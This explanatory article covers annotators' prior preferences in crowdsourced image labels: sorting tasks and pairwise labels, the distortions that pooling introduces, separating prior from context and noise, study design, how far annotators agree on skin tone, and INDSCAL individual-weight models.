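# Modelling annotators' prior biases in crowdsourced image labels and separating them from the data

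## What an annotator's prior is and how it enters image labels

Most image-recognition systems learn from examples that people, called annotators, have labelled or grouped by hand. Annotators differ in what they notice. One attends mainly to the gender of the people in an image, another to their skin colour, and some keep the same habit from one batch of images to the next. The *annotator prior* is an annotator's standing tendency to use certain visible properties, whatever the images are. (The term is unrelated to the prior distributions of Bayesian statistics.) This tendency affects the labels, so anyone who wants to learn about the images from the labels has to work out how much the annotator influenced them.

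Suppose a researcher asks three people to group four photographs of faces by similarity. Face A is a smiling dark-skinned woman, B a light-skinned woman with a serious expression, C a dark-skinned man with a serious expression, and D a smiling light-skinned man. The first person sorts by gender, pairing A with B and C with D. The second sorts by skin colour, pairing A with C and B with D. The third sorts by expression, pairing A with D and B with C. All three groupings are correct. The researcher's software then converts each grouping into *pairwise labels*, which record whether the annotator put each pair of images in the same group.

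| Pair | Sorting by gender | Sorting by skin colour | Sorting by expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | same | different | different |
| A and C | different | same | different |
| A and D | different | different | same |
| B and C | different | different | same |
| B and D | different | same | different |
| C and D | same | different | different |

Each pair counts as "same" for exactly one of the three people, and any two of them agree on two of the six pairs. A researcher who saw these columns without their headings would find heavy disagreement and could easily take it for carelessness.

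An *attribute* is a property on which one can compare images, such as skin colour. Attributes concern appearance only, so "gender" here means how a person's gender expression looks to the annotator. In *A View From Somewhere*, Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023) reject the idea that anyone can infer a person's social identity from an image alone.

Researchers often convert pairwise labels into an *embedding*, which gives every image a position in a space where nearby images count as similar. No single set of distances suits both people, because the one who sorts by gender would place A and B close together and far from C and D, while the one who sorts by skin colour would place A next to C.

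The other common kind of label is the class label, such as "smiling", which an annotator chooses for one image at a time from a list the researcher wrote. Because the researcher has already chosen the attribute, the annotator's prior has less influence on the label. The prior can still affect it, for example if an annotator expects women to smile and so requires a broader smile from a woman than from a man before choosing "smiling".

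Researchers usually do not know their annotators. Crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk let anyone hire large numbers of people on demand for small paid tasks. These workers vary a good deal in knowledge and dedication (see the survey *Trustworthy Human Computation*, Kashima, Oyama and colleagues, 2022), and some are "spam workers" who want the most money for the least effort. The main defence is to give several people the same task and combine their answers. This works well against spam, but less well when people disagree because they have answered different questions.

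The way researchers collect pairwise labels makes this worse. In *Context Embedding Networks*, Kim, Mac Aodha and Perona (2017) asked annotators to sort each grid of 24 images into at most ten groups. One grid contains 276 pairs, so one person's choice of criterion determines 276 labels. The roughly 170,000 pairwise labels in their collection of celebrity faces come from only 620 sortings by 94 people. The work can also be divided very unevenly. In an experiment on photographs of scenes in *Crowdclustering*, by Gomes, Welinder and colleagues, the most active fifth of the annotators did nearly 80% of the work.

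### Preference, error and prejudice

Researchers tend to call all of this "bias", a word that *ECCV Caption* (2022), a work on matching images with captions, describes as overloaded. Three of its meanings matter for annotators. A *preference* is a leaning towards one valid criterion over others. Everyday English uses "bias" this way, as *Defining bias in AI-systems* (2025) points out, although people who discuss AI mostly mean something closer to bigotry. An *error tendency* is a tendency to give incorrect labels, which is roughly what *ECCV Caption* means by a biased annotation process. *Prejudice* is a negative attitude towards a social group. An annotator prior is a preference, and it may or may not come with an error tendency or prejudice.

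When a question leaves the criterion open, no preference among valid criteria is wrong. "Put similar faces together" does not specify in what respect the faces should be similar, so each annotator has to choose a criterion, and so does an expert. Gomes and colleagues compared their crowd's groupings with a single expert's categories, but conceded that these were a convenient baseline and not necessarily the "uniquely valid way" to divide the images.

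*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) classes differing labels as variation when annotators have valid reasons for them, and a label as an error when the reason for it is invalid. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) gives sloppiness, misread instructions and interface faults as examples of invalid reasons.

The instruction can turn a preference into an error, though. For the celebrity faces, Kim and colleagues told annotators to sort each grid by one of four attributes: gender, expression, skin colour or gaze direction. In about 19.1% of the completed grids the annotators either used something else, such as sunglasses, or did not separate the images into groups at all. The names that people typed for their groups include "Hat, No Hat" and "Humble, Arrogant". Sorting by hats is a good answer to the question which faces are similar, and a wrong answer to an instruction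 that lists four other attributes. (Humility is a harder case, since it is doubtful that a photograph shows it.)

The best evidence on how much apparent error is really variation comes from text. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another and explain each label, and later had them judge whether the labels and explanations were valid. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed these data under two definitions of error. The odds of an error were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for the rest when an error meant a departure from the consensus, but somewhat lower when it meant a label that its own author later rejected. People departed from the consensus on ambiguous items but mostly stood by what they had written, which is a reason not to treat the consensus as the truth and every other label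 as a mistake. The ninefold figure needs some caution because ambiguity was measured from the pattern of annotations, and only four annotators took part.

Sorting every grid of faces by skin colour is the preference most easily taken for prejudice. Experiments on how people use race in simple tasks give little support for inferring prejudice from such a preference. In *The impact of social norms on navigating race*, Meyers, Williams and colleagues (2021) asked 91 Asian students in Hawai'i to identify a target among 30 photographs of faces with as few yes-or-no questions as possible. The faces varied by race, gender and background colour, so a question about any of these eliminated roughly half the faces. Of the students, 84.6% mentioned race in at least one of four rounds. Their reasons were mostly practical: race narrowed down the options or was easy to see.

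In a later experiment, Meyers and colleagues showed some students a video of a supposed earlier player, who explained that people in Hawai'i do not use race "because it's racist". Of these students, 67.6% never mentioned race, compared with 2.6% of those who saw no video. Assignment to the video was random, so a difference in prejudice is unlikely to explain the gap. The video had changed the students' idea of what was acceptable. An annotator's use of skin colour may likewise depend partly on what they think the researcher will approve of.

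Avoiding mention of skin colour is also weak evidence about an annotator's prior. *Color blindness and interracial interaction* (Norton, Sommers and colleagues, 2006) found that White participants were good at sorting faces by race but were less likely to describe people by race with a Black partner than with a White one. Those who avoided mentioning race made less eye contact with Black partners and seemed less friendly.

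Some evidence does link racial categorisation to prejudice. In *Racial Categorization Predicts Implicit Racial Bias in Preschool Children*, Chinese and Indian preschoolers who were better at categorising faces by race had a stronger implicit bias in favour of their own race, so the two may well go together across a population. But the study measured how accurately the children could sort faces by race, not whether they chose to. A correlation across many children is also weak evidence that any one annotator is prejudiced.

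### Prior, context and noise

One sorting is also not enough to establish that an annotator has a prior. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with three imagined annotators. Annotator 1 has no strong prior and groups the faces by gender because gender happens to stand out among those on the screen. Annotator 2 also groups by gender, but because of a strong prior for it. Annotator 3 sees the same faces as annotator 1 but groups them by expression, because a prior for expression outweighs how much gender stands out.

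The *context* is the set of images that appear together. Annotators 1 and 2 sort by the same criterion, annotator 1 because of the context and annotator 2 because of a prior. Those two sortings alone cannot show which annotator has the prior, but sortings of further grids might. If the next grid has faces of many skin colours and only two men, annotator 1 will probably switch to skin colour, while annotator 2 will probably still pick out the two men.

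Context affects annotators' answers in practice. When Gomes and colleagues showed people 36 scenes at a time, mostly outdoors, the model they fitted to the answers grouped several kinds of room into one indoor category. They suspected that the mixture was the cause and ran the task again with only indoor scenes. This time the model separated kitchens, living rooms and offices. Context also changes similarity judgements outside image labelling. Andrews and colleagues cite an older psychological finding that people judge snakes and raccoons to be more alike when they think of them as pets.

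Noise is the part of the labels left over after accounting for the images and the annotator's stable tendencies. Chew and colleagues attribute it to passing circumstances such as fatigue, distraction or a noisy room, and treat it separately from those tendencies. Only a prior recurs in the same form on the annotator's next grid, so the two are hard to tell apart from a single grid. One annotator in the scenes experiment completed only one task, and Gomes and colleagues concluded from inspecting the labels that the person had entered them largely at random. An eccentric but consistent criterion might have produced similar labels.

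Real annotators resemble the imagined ones. Among the people who sorted celebrity faces for Kim and colleagues, worker 24 used skin colour on all ten grids. The software had filled the grids at random, so skin colour is very unlikely to have stood out in every one, and a prior is the natural explanation. Worker 35 relied mainly on expression and worker 45 on gender. Worker 88 used a variety of attributes, which Kim and colleagues explain by context, though someone who picked attributes on a whim would leave a similar record. All of them chose from a list of four attributes, so their records are evidence of a preference only within that list. Worker 24 might have sorted by hairstyle if the instruction had left the choice open.

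### What pooling does to the labels

The simplest response to disagreement is to pool the labels, treating them as if one person had given them all. For the four faces, this means averaging the three columns of the table. Every pair is "same" for one person in three, so every pair gets a similarity of one third, and the average loses the clear structure that each person saw. A majority vote also loses this structure, because for every pair, two of the three people put the faces in different groups. The vote therefore puts each face in a group of its own, though nobody sorted them that way.

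When annotators' preferences are unevenly split, the average similarities have structure, but that structure depends on whom the researcher hired. Suppose six annotators out of ten sort the faces by gender, three by skin colour and one by expression. The two pairs that match in gender get a similarity of 0.6, those that match in skin colour 0.3, and those that match in expression 0.1. No annotator compares faces by this weighted mixture. The majority vote returns the sorting by gender, and the other four annotators agree with it on only two pairs out of six. A quality check that compares people with the majority would flag these four as unreliable, although they only had a different preference. With ten other annotators, the labels taken as the truth and the people flagged as unreliable could both have been different.

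Worse, the damage may not be visible in the pooled data. Psychologists found this problem in averaged similarity ratings well before crowdsourcing. *On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects When Using Multidimensional Scaling* concludes that averaging fundamentally changes the structure of the data. Multidimensional scaling, a standard method for turning such ratings into an embedding, often fits the averages very well even when it fits none of the individuals, so a good fit to pooled data is not evidence that the embedding describes any one person.

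Experiments with images support the same conclusion. Gomes and colleagues fitted their model to groupings of bird photographs twice, once describing each annotator separately and once treating all the groupings as one person's work. They measured how far the resulting categories were from the true species, with zero a perfect match. The version with individual annotators scored 1.103 and the pooled version 1.721. For stoneflies the gap was smaller, 2.448 against 2.735. The test measures agreement with biologists, so it is only indirect evidence that the model with individual annotators describes them better.

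A more direct test is to predict what a known annotator will do with a new grid. Kim and colleagues tried this with close-up patches of the human retina, which 62 people had grouped without instructions about attributes. A model that assumed everyone judged similarity the same way predicted 58.1% of the labels correctly. One that allowed for differences between annotators reached about 67%, and adding the context brought it to 69.4%. The annotators had found the retinas difficult and often stuck to one attribute throughout, and knowing who did the sorting helps most in that situation.

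The alternative to pooling is to keep distinctions that some annotators ignore. Gomes and colleagues describe one person who sorts objects into tall and short and another who sorts them into red and blue. Averaging their labels would blur the two distinctions. One can instead keep four groups (tall red, short red, tall blue and short blue) and describe each person by which groups they merge.

The researcher then has to estimate each person's tendency and decide what to do with the estimate. Estimating it requires labels from the same person on several different grids and a model that can separate the prior from the context and from noise. For the decision, Chew and colleagues suggest looking at where the disagreement comes from. Combining the labels into one answer is reasonable if the disagreement comes mostly from items that everyone finds hard, but if it comes mostly from stable differences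 between people, the researcher should model the annotators individually or keep the whole spread of their answers. For photographs of people, the decision is not only statistical, because a classifier trained on the labels can learn the annotators' habits and apply them to people who had no part in the labelling.

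## Collecting labels so that annotators' priors can be estimated

How much labels can show about an annotator depends on the task and on which images each person sees, so researchers have to decide both before labelling starts. A good model can compensate for some noise in the labels, but not for the missing data when an annotator has sorted only one grid of images.

### Four kinds of task

Sorting a grid produces the most labels per task. A grid of M images contains M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so going from 24 images to 36 raises the number of pairwise labels from 276 to 630. But these labels are far from independent. Someone who splits 24 faces into two groups makes only 23 two-way choices, because the first face can go in either group, and usually makes them all by the same criterion, so for estimating a prior, one grid is closer to a single observation than to 276.

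The main drawback of sorting is the time it takes. Gomes and colleagues point out that the time per task grows faster than the number of images, and that showing more images on a screen makes each one smaller. They still preferred sorting to asking annotators how far apart two images are, which they expected to be more laborious. Sorting also makes it hard to separate an annotator's criterion from the level of detail they use. Kim and colleagues imagine a grid of squares, triangles, circles and stars. One person divides it into squares and everything else, and another into the four shapes. Both sorted by shape, but their labels differ for every triangle-circle pair. Asking annotators to name their groups, as Kim and colleagues did, helps settle such cases. It may also change the sorting, since someone who would rather not be seen using skin colour could switch to another criterion if they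 have to type it.

In an odd-one-out task, the annotator sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. In the earlier example, face A is a smiling dark-skinned woman, B is a light-skinned woman with a serious expression, and C is a dark-skinned man with a serious expression. An annotator who compares them by gender will pick C, by skin colour B, and by expression A, so a single choice shows which criterion they used. In most triplets the choice indicates the criterion less clearly, so researchers need many judgements from each person. Andrews and colleagues collected 638,180 judgements from 1,645 annotators, about 390 each, and paid them 15 dollars an hour. These covered only 0.003% of the possible triplets of their 4,921 faces.

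Andrews and colleagues chose this format partly because nobody has to put a person in a category. The third face also gives the annotator something to compare against, and changing it can bring out a different attribute of the other two. Annotators who are asked only whether two faces are similar may not know which kinds of similarity count. A "yes" could come from an annotator who judges by gender or from one who finds most faces similar. Judging pairs is simple to set up, but each answer gives only one label, and 300 images make 44,850 pairs.

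Class labels show the least about an annotator's criterion because the researcher has already chosen the attribute. To detect a subtler effect, such as an annotator using a stricter standard to judge whether women are smiling, the researcher needs either correct answers for comparison or matched images.

### How the other images change an answer

*Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) reports the best-known experiments on context. In one, two groups of 50 people saw a drawing of a neutral face above three others and chose which of the three was most similar to it. Both groups' choices included a frowning face and a smiling face, but the third was a second smiling face for one group and a second frowning face for the other. A version with countries used groups of 35.

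| Compared with | Extra option | First choice | Second choice | Chose the extra option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral face | Second smiling face | Frowning face, 44% | Smiling face, 42% | 14% |
| Neutral face | Second frowning face | Frowning face, 12% | Smiling face, 80% | 8% |
| Austria | Poland | Sweden, 49% | Hungary, 36% | 15% |
| Austria | Norway | Sweden, 14% | Hungary, 60% | 26% |

Tversky's explanation is that an attribute counts for more when it helps divide the set at hand. If the set has two smiling faces, people tend to divide it by who is smiling, so they group the neutral face with the frowning one. If it has two frowning faces, they tend to group the neutral face with the smiling one instead. The shift for Austria was unusually large, as the average over 20 such comparisons of countries was 9 percentage points.

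Vote splitting is a simpler explanation for part of the shift, because it doesn't require anyone's idea of similarity to change. When the extra face is smiling, people who think a neutral face looks most like a smiling one have two faces to choose from, so the original smiling face loses some of their votes. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated the experiments with larger samples of Dutch students and Mechanical Turk workers, and found an average shift of 4.75 points. They then asked people to rank all three options, which removes the effect of split votes. Over the four samples, the remaining shift was not distinguishable from zero, although it was still 17.5 points among the Mechanical Turk workers who saw the faces.

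Context had a much more dependable effect on how people grouped the images. When Evers and Lakens asked other participants to divide the four faces into two groups, between 78% and 89% grouped them as Tversky's account predicts for the set they saw. Sorting a grid is the same kind of task, so an annotator's groups may depend heavily on the other images in the grid, even if their sense of how similar two faces are hardly changes.

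Even when annotators judge one pair at a time, the other pairs in the session provide context that affects their judgements. Tversky had people rate the similarity of neighbouring countries, and the average rating was higher when the list included both European and American pairs than when all the pairs came from one continent.

The indoor scenes described earlier are an example with photographs, since people told the rooms apart only after the outdoor scenes were removed. Gomes and colleagues also made separate grids for other categories, with different results. The mountain scenes stayed together because people could not divide them consistently, while the highway scenes split into three groups by number of cars, a distinction absent from the expert's categories. Context may not fully explain the finer distinctions between rooms. A grid containing only rooms compares every room with every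 other, so the indoor grids also produced far more labels for pairs of rooms.

Researchers can also choose the context. Kim and colleagues generated ten million random grids and kept those in which their model estimated that mainly one attribute stood out. In the example they print, the people are much alike in gender and skin colour but look in different directions. Such grids could collect labels about gaze efficiently, although Kim and colleagues do not report trying them on annotators, and the method needs a model already trained on earlier labels. The grids would reveal little about priors, since almost anyone would sort them by gaze. A grid in which several attributes vary about equally leaves more of the choice to the annotator.

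### Which person should see which grid

If each person sorts only one grid, we cannot separate their prior from the context, as the example of the three imagined annotators showed. Hiring more people to sort one new grid each does not help, because each new person adds a new context.

Having two people sort the same two grids helps separate priors from context. If one person sorts by gender both times and the other by skin colour both times, the criterion depends on the person, which suggests priors. If both sort by gender on the first grid and by skin colour on the second, it depends on the grid, which suggests context. Real data will usually show a mixture of the two, and people are not perfectly consistent, so two grids per person are too few in practice. A researcher mainly needs to record who sorted each grid and how, give each person several grids, and give each grid to several people.

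Each record has to include an identifier for the grid and one for the annotator, which can be a pseudonym. Many datasets publish only a majority vote, and nobody can estimate individual priors from that. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) provides the separate answers as well as the vote, along with the annotators' self-reported age, gender, nationality and skin tone.

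Kim and colleagues required each person to complete at least ten grids before being paid. Ten is enough to detect a strong prior. If each of the four attributes were equally likely to stand out in a random grid, an annotator who followed the context would have about a one-in-a-million chance of choosing skin colour ten times in a row. Detecting a weaker prior takes more grids. Not everyone seems to have met the requirement, since the 94 people produced 620 sortings, an average of fewer than seven each.

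Their collection has another gap. The total of about 170,000 labels is what 620 grids produce when each is sorted once, so it seems that no two people sorted the same grid. Any separation of prior from context then depends on the model's assumptions about how different grids compare. Gomes and colleagues did give each grid to several people, and never gave the same grid to one person twice. In their design, N is the number of images, M the number in a grid, V the average number of different grids that contain each image, and R the number of people who sort each grid. The number of sortings is then

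H = R × NV/M, with NV/M rounded up.

With 300 images in grids of 24, V = 6 and R = 5, there are 75 different grids and 375 sortings, which 38 people could complete by doing about ten each.

The grids must share some images, or we can't tell how an image in one grid relates to an image in another. They don't need to cover every pair, because some relations can be inferred from others. If a and b belong together and so do b and c, then a and c probably do too. Gomes and colleagues rely on this inference, but it only holds when both pairs are grouped by the same criterion. If one person groups two women together and another groups the second woman with a man of the same skin colour, we can't infer anything about how the first woman relates to the man.

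Researchers should assign grids to annotators at random, because otherwise someone who happens to receive mostly indoor scenes may look like a person who makes fine distinctions between rooms. Shuffling the positions of the images is also worthwhile, since Kim and colleagues assume that the arrangement has no effect but concede that it might. Gomes and colleagues suggest that choosing each new grid for its expected information could be more efficient than random sampling. If that choice depends on a person's previous answers, though, context and prior are confounded again, so it would be sensible to give everyone some random grids as well.

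Crowdsourced work is hard to divide evenly because annotators can stop when they like. In the scenes experiment, one annotator who completed 74 tasks made finer distinctions than another who completed 15, and Gomes and colleagues suspect that seeing more images was the reason. An annotator's apparent prior may therefore partly reflect practice. Gomes and colleagues also found that, for the same number of remaining tasks, removing the many people who had done little harmed the categories more than removing the few who had done most. A researcher on a fixed budget has to balance the benefit of having many annotators against the need for several grids from each.

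### Matched probes

A matched probe is a pair of items that differ in a single attribute and go to the same annotator. If the person answers differently, that attribute is the likely reason. Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Social Biases of Crowd Workers using Counterfactual Queries*, propose mixing such pairs into ordinary labelling work. In their example, annotators read short profiles and rate from 1 to 5 how likely a person is to commit another crime within two years. One profile describes Melvin Stewart, a 44-year-old Black man charged with burglary, who has three prior convictions. Much later, the same annotator reads about William Mulligan, a 43-year-old White man with the same charge and record. The bias score is the average difference over n such pairs,

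bias = (1/n) Σ |label(Qᵢ) − label(CQᵢ)|,

where Qᵢ is the original profile and CQᵢ is its counterpart.

The score needs no correct answers, so it suits questions that have none. Ghai and colleagues also expect annotators to respond more honestly than they would to a questionnaire, in which people tend to present themselves well. This depends on annotators not noticing the test, so the researchers put the two profiles far apart and change the name and age. The new name and age weaken the match, since an annotator might react to the age or to what a name suggests about someone's background.

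Taking the absolute value of the differences is a more serious problem. Suppose one annotator rates the Black man one point higher in all four pairs, while another rates him one point higher in two pairs and one point lower in the other two. Both get a score of 1, although the second may only be inconsistent. Averaging the signed differences gives 1 for the first annotator and 0 for the second. Repeating some profiles unchanged would also show how much a person's ratings vary by chance. Ghai and colleagues had not tested the method, and *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (Ghai, 2023) still lists it under future work.

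Matched photographs are harder to find than matched profiles, because attributes occur together in real people. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) examined portraits of members of parliament that researchers had used to test gender classifiers. Hardly any of the light-skinned women had short hair, so an effect of hair length could easily be mistaken for an effect of skin colour. The team instead generated artificial faces and asked people to describe a sample of them. They used the descriptions to work out how to change one attribute, such as skin tone, without changing the others. Because the generator still sometimes changed other attributes, they had people check the results.

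Balakrishnan and colleagues built these faces to test algorithms, but they could also be used to test annotators. However, people judge whether two faces match. If most people see the same smile as weaker on a darker face, the people checking the pairs will accept a pair as equal only when the darker face smiles more broadly. Annotators with this common bias would then appear to have none. Such tests can compare one annotator with others, but they are likely to miss a *shared bias*, meaning one that most annotators have.

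### How far people agree about skin tone

Much fairness research requires the skin tone of the people in images, which researchers usually get by asking annotators. Their answers are not very reliable. Garcia and colleagues had three annotators label the skin tone of the person in each of about 26,500 image regions. They used the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists devised to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. All three annotators agreed on 27.1% of the regions, and Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.24. For gender, all three agreed on 92.5% of the regions, and kappa was 0.89.

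Much of the disagreement was between neighbouring skin types. When Garcia and colleagues merged the six types into lighter and darker, full agreement rose to 80.0% and kappa to 0.59. But annotators can agree without being accurate. Garcia and colleagues suspect that their annotators agreed fairly well about ethnicity because they had similar backgrounds. Nearly three quarters were from the United States, and only 14.3% described their own skin as one of the three darker types.

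A newer dataset appears to have done worse on exact agreement but much better on intraclass correlation. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) used the ten-tone Monk scale. Its annotators gave exactly the same tone in 38.8% of cases, yet the intraclass correlation was 0.939 out of a maximum of 1. This statistic is the share of the variation in the labels that comes from differences between the people in the photographs rather than from disagreement between annotators.

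The two figures are compatible. The annotators were within one tone of each other in 88% of cases, with 49.2% of pairs exactly one tone apart. If the other 12% were all two tones apart, the average squared difference would be 0.492 × 1 + 0.12 × 4, or about 0.97. Half of that, 0.49, is the variance due to disagreement. Matias and colleagues had chosen 100 people for each tone, and labels spread evenly over ten tones have a variance of 8.25. Disagreement makes up about 6% of this, which leaves a correlation of about 0.94. If the labels had been spread evenly over only four neighbouring tones, with a variance of 1.25, the same disagreements would have given a correlation of about 0.61.

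So the annotators put people in much the same order from light to dark, but often chose different labels. The version of the correlation that Matias and colleagues report also ignores constant differences, such as one annotator always choosing a darker tone than another. That is exactly the sort of habit a study of annotators would look for. (It was probably small here, because Krippendorff's alpha, which does count such differences, was 0.935.)

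In *FACET*, Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) had three annotators each choose at least two neighbouring Monk tones for each person, because an annotator's own skin tone can affect how they see other people's. The dataset reports how often each tone was chosen. These counts preserve the uncertainty about a person's skin tone, but they do not show whether the same annotator kept choosing darker tones.

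Other recent datasets have no disagreement to study. For most of the 3,564 people in their dataset, Matias and colleagues have a label from only one annotator. Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026), in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, took ethnicity and gender labels from FairFace, an existing face-analysis model, and had one person correct its apparent mistakes. Where that person was in doubt, the ethnicity was recorded as "Unsure". The analysis excluded these images, which made up about 8% of the larger of the two datasets. The procedure is cheap and consistent, but with one model and one person there are no differences between annotators to estimate, so if that person tends to see ambiguous faces as Caucasian, the bias can't be detected from the labels.

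### Self-reports and measurements

One alternative to guessing is to ask the people in the photographs. Sony AI did this for its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or regions, according to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*. Participants gave informed consent and reported details such as their age, pronouns and ancestry. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) reports that they could choose several regions for their ancestry. This is still unusual. Only four of the 27 earlier datasets that the paper compares with FHIBE mention consent from the people shown.

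Self-reports are expensive to collect, as FHIBE's creators acknowledge in a summary by Nature Asia, and data protection law restricts the collection of demographic information, according to Andrews and colleagues. Self-reports are also judgements. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet*, count reporting demographic details and skin tone among the subjective parts of the task, and Gustafson and colleagues cite evidence that people find even their own skin tone hard to label. Annotators judge only appearance, so one who accurately sorts faces by apparent skin colour can still disagree with the self-reports.

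Skin colour, unlike identity, is something one can measure. A common measure is the individual typology angle,

ITA = arctan((L* − 50)/b*) × 180/π,

where L* is lightness and b* is the position of the colour between blue and yellow. Higher angles mean lighter skin. Matias and colleagues object that the formula ignores redness, which leads to systematic errors. It is also very sensitive to lighting when the values come from an ordinary photograph. With b* at 15, a rise in L* from 50 to 65 moves the angle from 0 to 45 degrees, and a brighter lamp can cause such a rise without any change in the person. Colorimeters and calibrated cameras largely solve this problem, but the person has to be there, which rules them out for photographs collected from the internet.

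Researchers still need repeated labels when they have self-reports or measurements, because these describe the person in the photograph, not the annotator. Self-reports and measurements are most useful as a reference. For example, if a few dozen photographs with measured skin colour are mixed into everyone's ordinary tasks, a researcher can see whether one annotator regularly chooses darker tones than another and whether all of them are wrong in the same direction.

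## Describing each annotator by weights on shared attributes

With several sortings from each annotator, a researcher can try to describe each person by a few weights, one per attribute, that measure how much the attribute counts for that person. By 1970, psychologists had developed a method for doing this with ratings of how similar two things are. Before that, as Heiser (2016) recounts in a talk on the method's history, they usually averaged everyone's ratings and made one map from the averages, assuming that the differences between people were random variation. An alternative from 1963 divided people into a few "points of view" and made a separate map for each. J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang objected that this was little better than making a map for every person, and that it would be very surprising if the maps had nothing in common.

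In their own method, *individual differences scaling* (INDSCAL), everyone shares one map, and each person stretches or shrinks its axes by personal weights. Heiser's written commentary for the Psychometric Society credits the model itself to Horan, who submitted a paper on it in 1964 and died before it appeared in 1969. Carroll and Chang added a way to estimate the weights. For annotator i, the distance between images j and k is

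dᵢ(j, k) = √( Σₜ wᵢₜ (xⱼₜ − xₖₜ)² ),

where xⱼₜ is the position of image j on axis t, and wᵢₜ is the weight of that axis for annotator i. The positions are the same for everyone. A weight of zero means that the annotator ignores the axis. Because the weights multiply squared differences, a weight of w stretches an axis by √w.

### Two annotators and one map

Leaving aside their expressions, the four faces from the beginning can be placed on a map with gender as the first axis and skin colour as the second. The dark-skinned woman A is at (0, 0), the light-skinned woman B at (0, 6), the dark-skinned man C at (6, 0) and the light-skinned man D at (6, 6). One annotator multiplies differences in gender by 1 and differences in skin colour by 0.2, which means weights of 1 and 0.04 in the formula. Another annotator does the reverse.

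| Pair | Differs in | Multipliers (1, 0.2) | Multipliers (0.2, 1) | Average multipliers (0.6, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | skin colour | 1.2 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| C and D | skin colour | 1.2 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| A and C | gender | 6.0 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| B and D | gender | 6.0 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| A and D | both | 6.1 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| B and C | both | 6.1 | 6.1 | 5.1 |

The annotator with multipliers (1, 0.2) will group the faces by gender, and the one with (0.2, 1) will group them by skin colour. With the average multipliers, every face has two neighbours at the same distance, so neither grouping is preferable. A researcher who saw only the averages would conclude that people care equally about gender and skin colour, but neither annotator does.

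Averaging the distances instead of the multipliers is no better. The average distance is 3.6 for the four pairs that differ in one attribute and 6.1 for the two that differ in both. No four points in ordinary space have those distances, because diagonals of 6.1 are too long for sides of 3.6. A scaling program would have to distort the distances to draw a map.

### Why differing weights fix the axes

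Ordinary multidimensional scaling does not fix the direction of the axes, because rotating the whole map changes no distances. The researcher therefore has to look at the images to guess which direction corresponds to gender.

Personal weights remove this freedom. If someone turns the map of the four faces by 45 degrees, one axis runs through A and D and the other through B and C. An annotator's weights then stretch the square along its diagonals, which produces a rhombus with four equal sides. A is therefore as far from B as from C, whatever the weights. But for the annotator who sorts by gender, these distances are 1.2 and 6, so the turned axes cannot be right.

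*Bayesian Mixed Multidimensional Scaling for Auditory Processing* (Rebaudo, Llanos and colleagues, 2022) gives the general argument. A set of weights is a diagonal matrix, whose off-diagonal entries are all zero. Rotating the axes generally makes some of those entries nonzero, so the result is no longer a set of weights, unless the rotation only swaps axes or reverses their direction.

The argument only works if annotators weight the attributes differently. If everyone had multipliers of (1, 0.2), the researcher could redraw the map as a rectangle of 6 by 1.2, give everyone equal weights, and rotate it freely. Disagreement between annotators, which looks like a nuisance in pooled labels, makes the axes identifiable, meaning that enough data would settle their direction.

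The order of the axes is still arbitrary, and so is which end of the skin-colour axis has the higher numbers. The position of the whole map is arbitrary too, since shifting it doesn't change the distances. So is the scale, because doubling the length of an axis and dividing everyone's weight on it by four leaves the weighted distances the same. A researcher can therefore tell from the weights that one annotator relies on gender more than another does, but not how much annotators in general rely on it, because a preference they all share just makes the map longer in that direction. The researcher also has to name the axes by looking at the images.

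### Estimating the weights, and what they leave out

To estimate the weights, Carroll and Chang first converted each person's distances into products of the form

bᵢ(j, k) = Σₜ wᵢₜ xⱼₜ xₖₜ.

This has three factors, the weight and two positions, and the algorithm treats the two sets of positions as if they were separate unknowns. When any two of the three sets are held fixed, ordinary linear regression gives the third, so the algorithm solves for each set in turn until the values converge.

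Takane, Young and de Leeuw (1977) point out in *Nonmetric Individual Differences Multidimensional Scaling* that no step of this procedure can worsen the fit. But they objected that it fits the products instead of the ratings and requires a complete set of ratings on a numerical scale. Their own program, ALSCAL, fits the ratings more directly and accepts missing or categorical answers. Researchers still use both methods, for example in *Learning Effects in Concept Association* (2026).

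INDSCAL studies require many ratings from each person. In *Just another pretty face*, participants rated all 435 pairs of 30 faces on a scale from 1 to 7. Crowd workers who can leave at any time will not rate every pair in a set of hundreds of images.

The weights also cannot express every difference between people. Suppose one annotator sees darker faces as more masculine. To them, the dark-skinned woman A and the light-skinned man D look more alike than they do to others, and the light-skinned woman B and the dark-skinned man C look less alike. On the square map, INDSCAL places the two pairs equally far apart for every annotator, whatever the weights, so it cannot represent this association, which is a serious omission for anyone interested in bias.

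A more general model, IDIOSCAL, replaces each person's diagonal matrix with an unrestricted one, as *Hierarchical Multidimensional Scaling for the Comparison of Musical Performance Styles* (2020) explains. It can represent the association, but its axes can again be rotated freely. Dunn and Harshman observe that this has made investigators reluctant to use such models, even where they would seem desirable.

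INDSCAL assumes that the dimensions are independent for each person, and it can mislead when they are not. MacCallum simulated people who violated this assumption and fitted INDSCAL to the data. The fit was extremely good, but the maps were systematically distorted and some of the weights were negative. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the assumption holds, though a negative weight is a sign that it may not.

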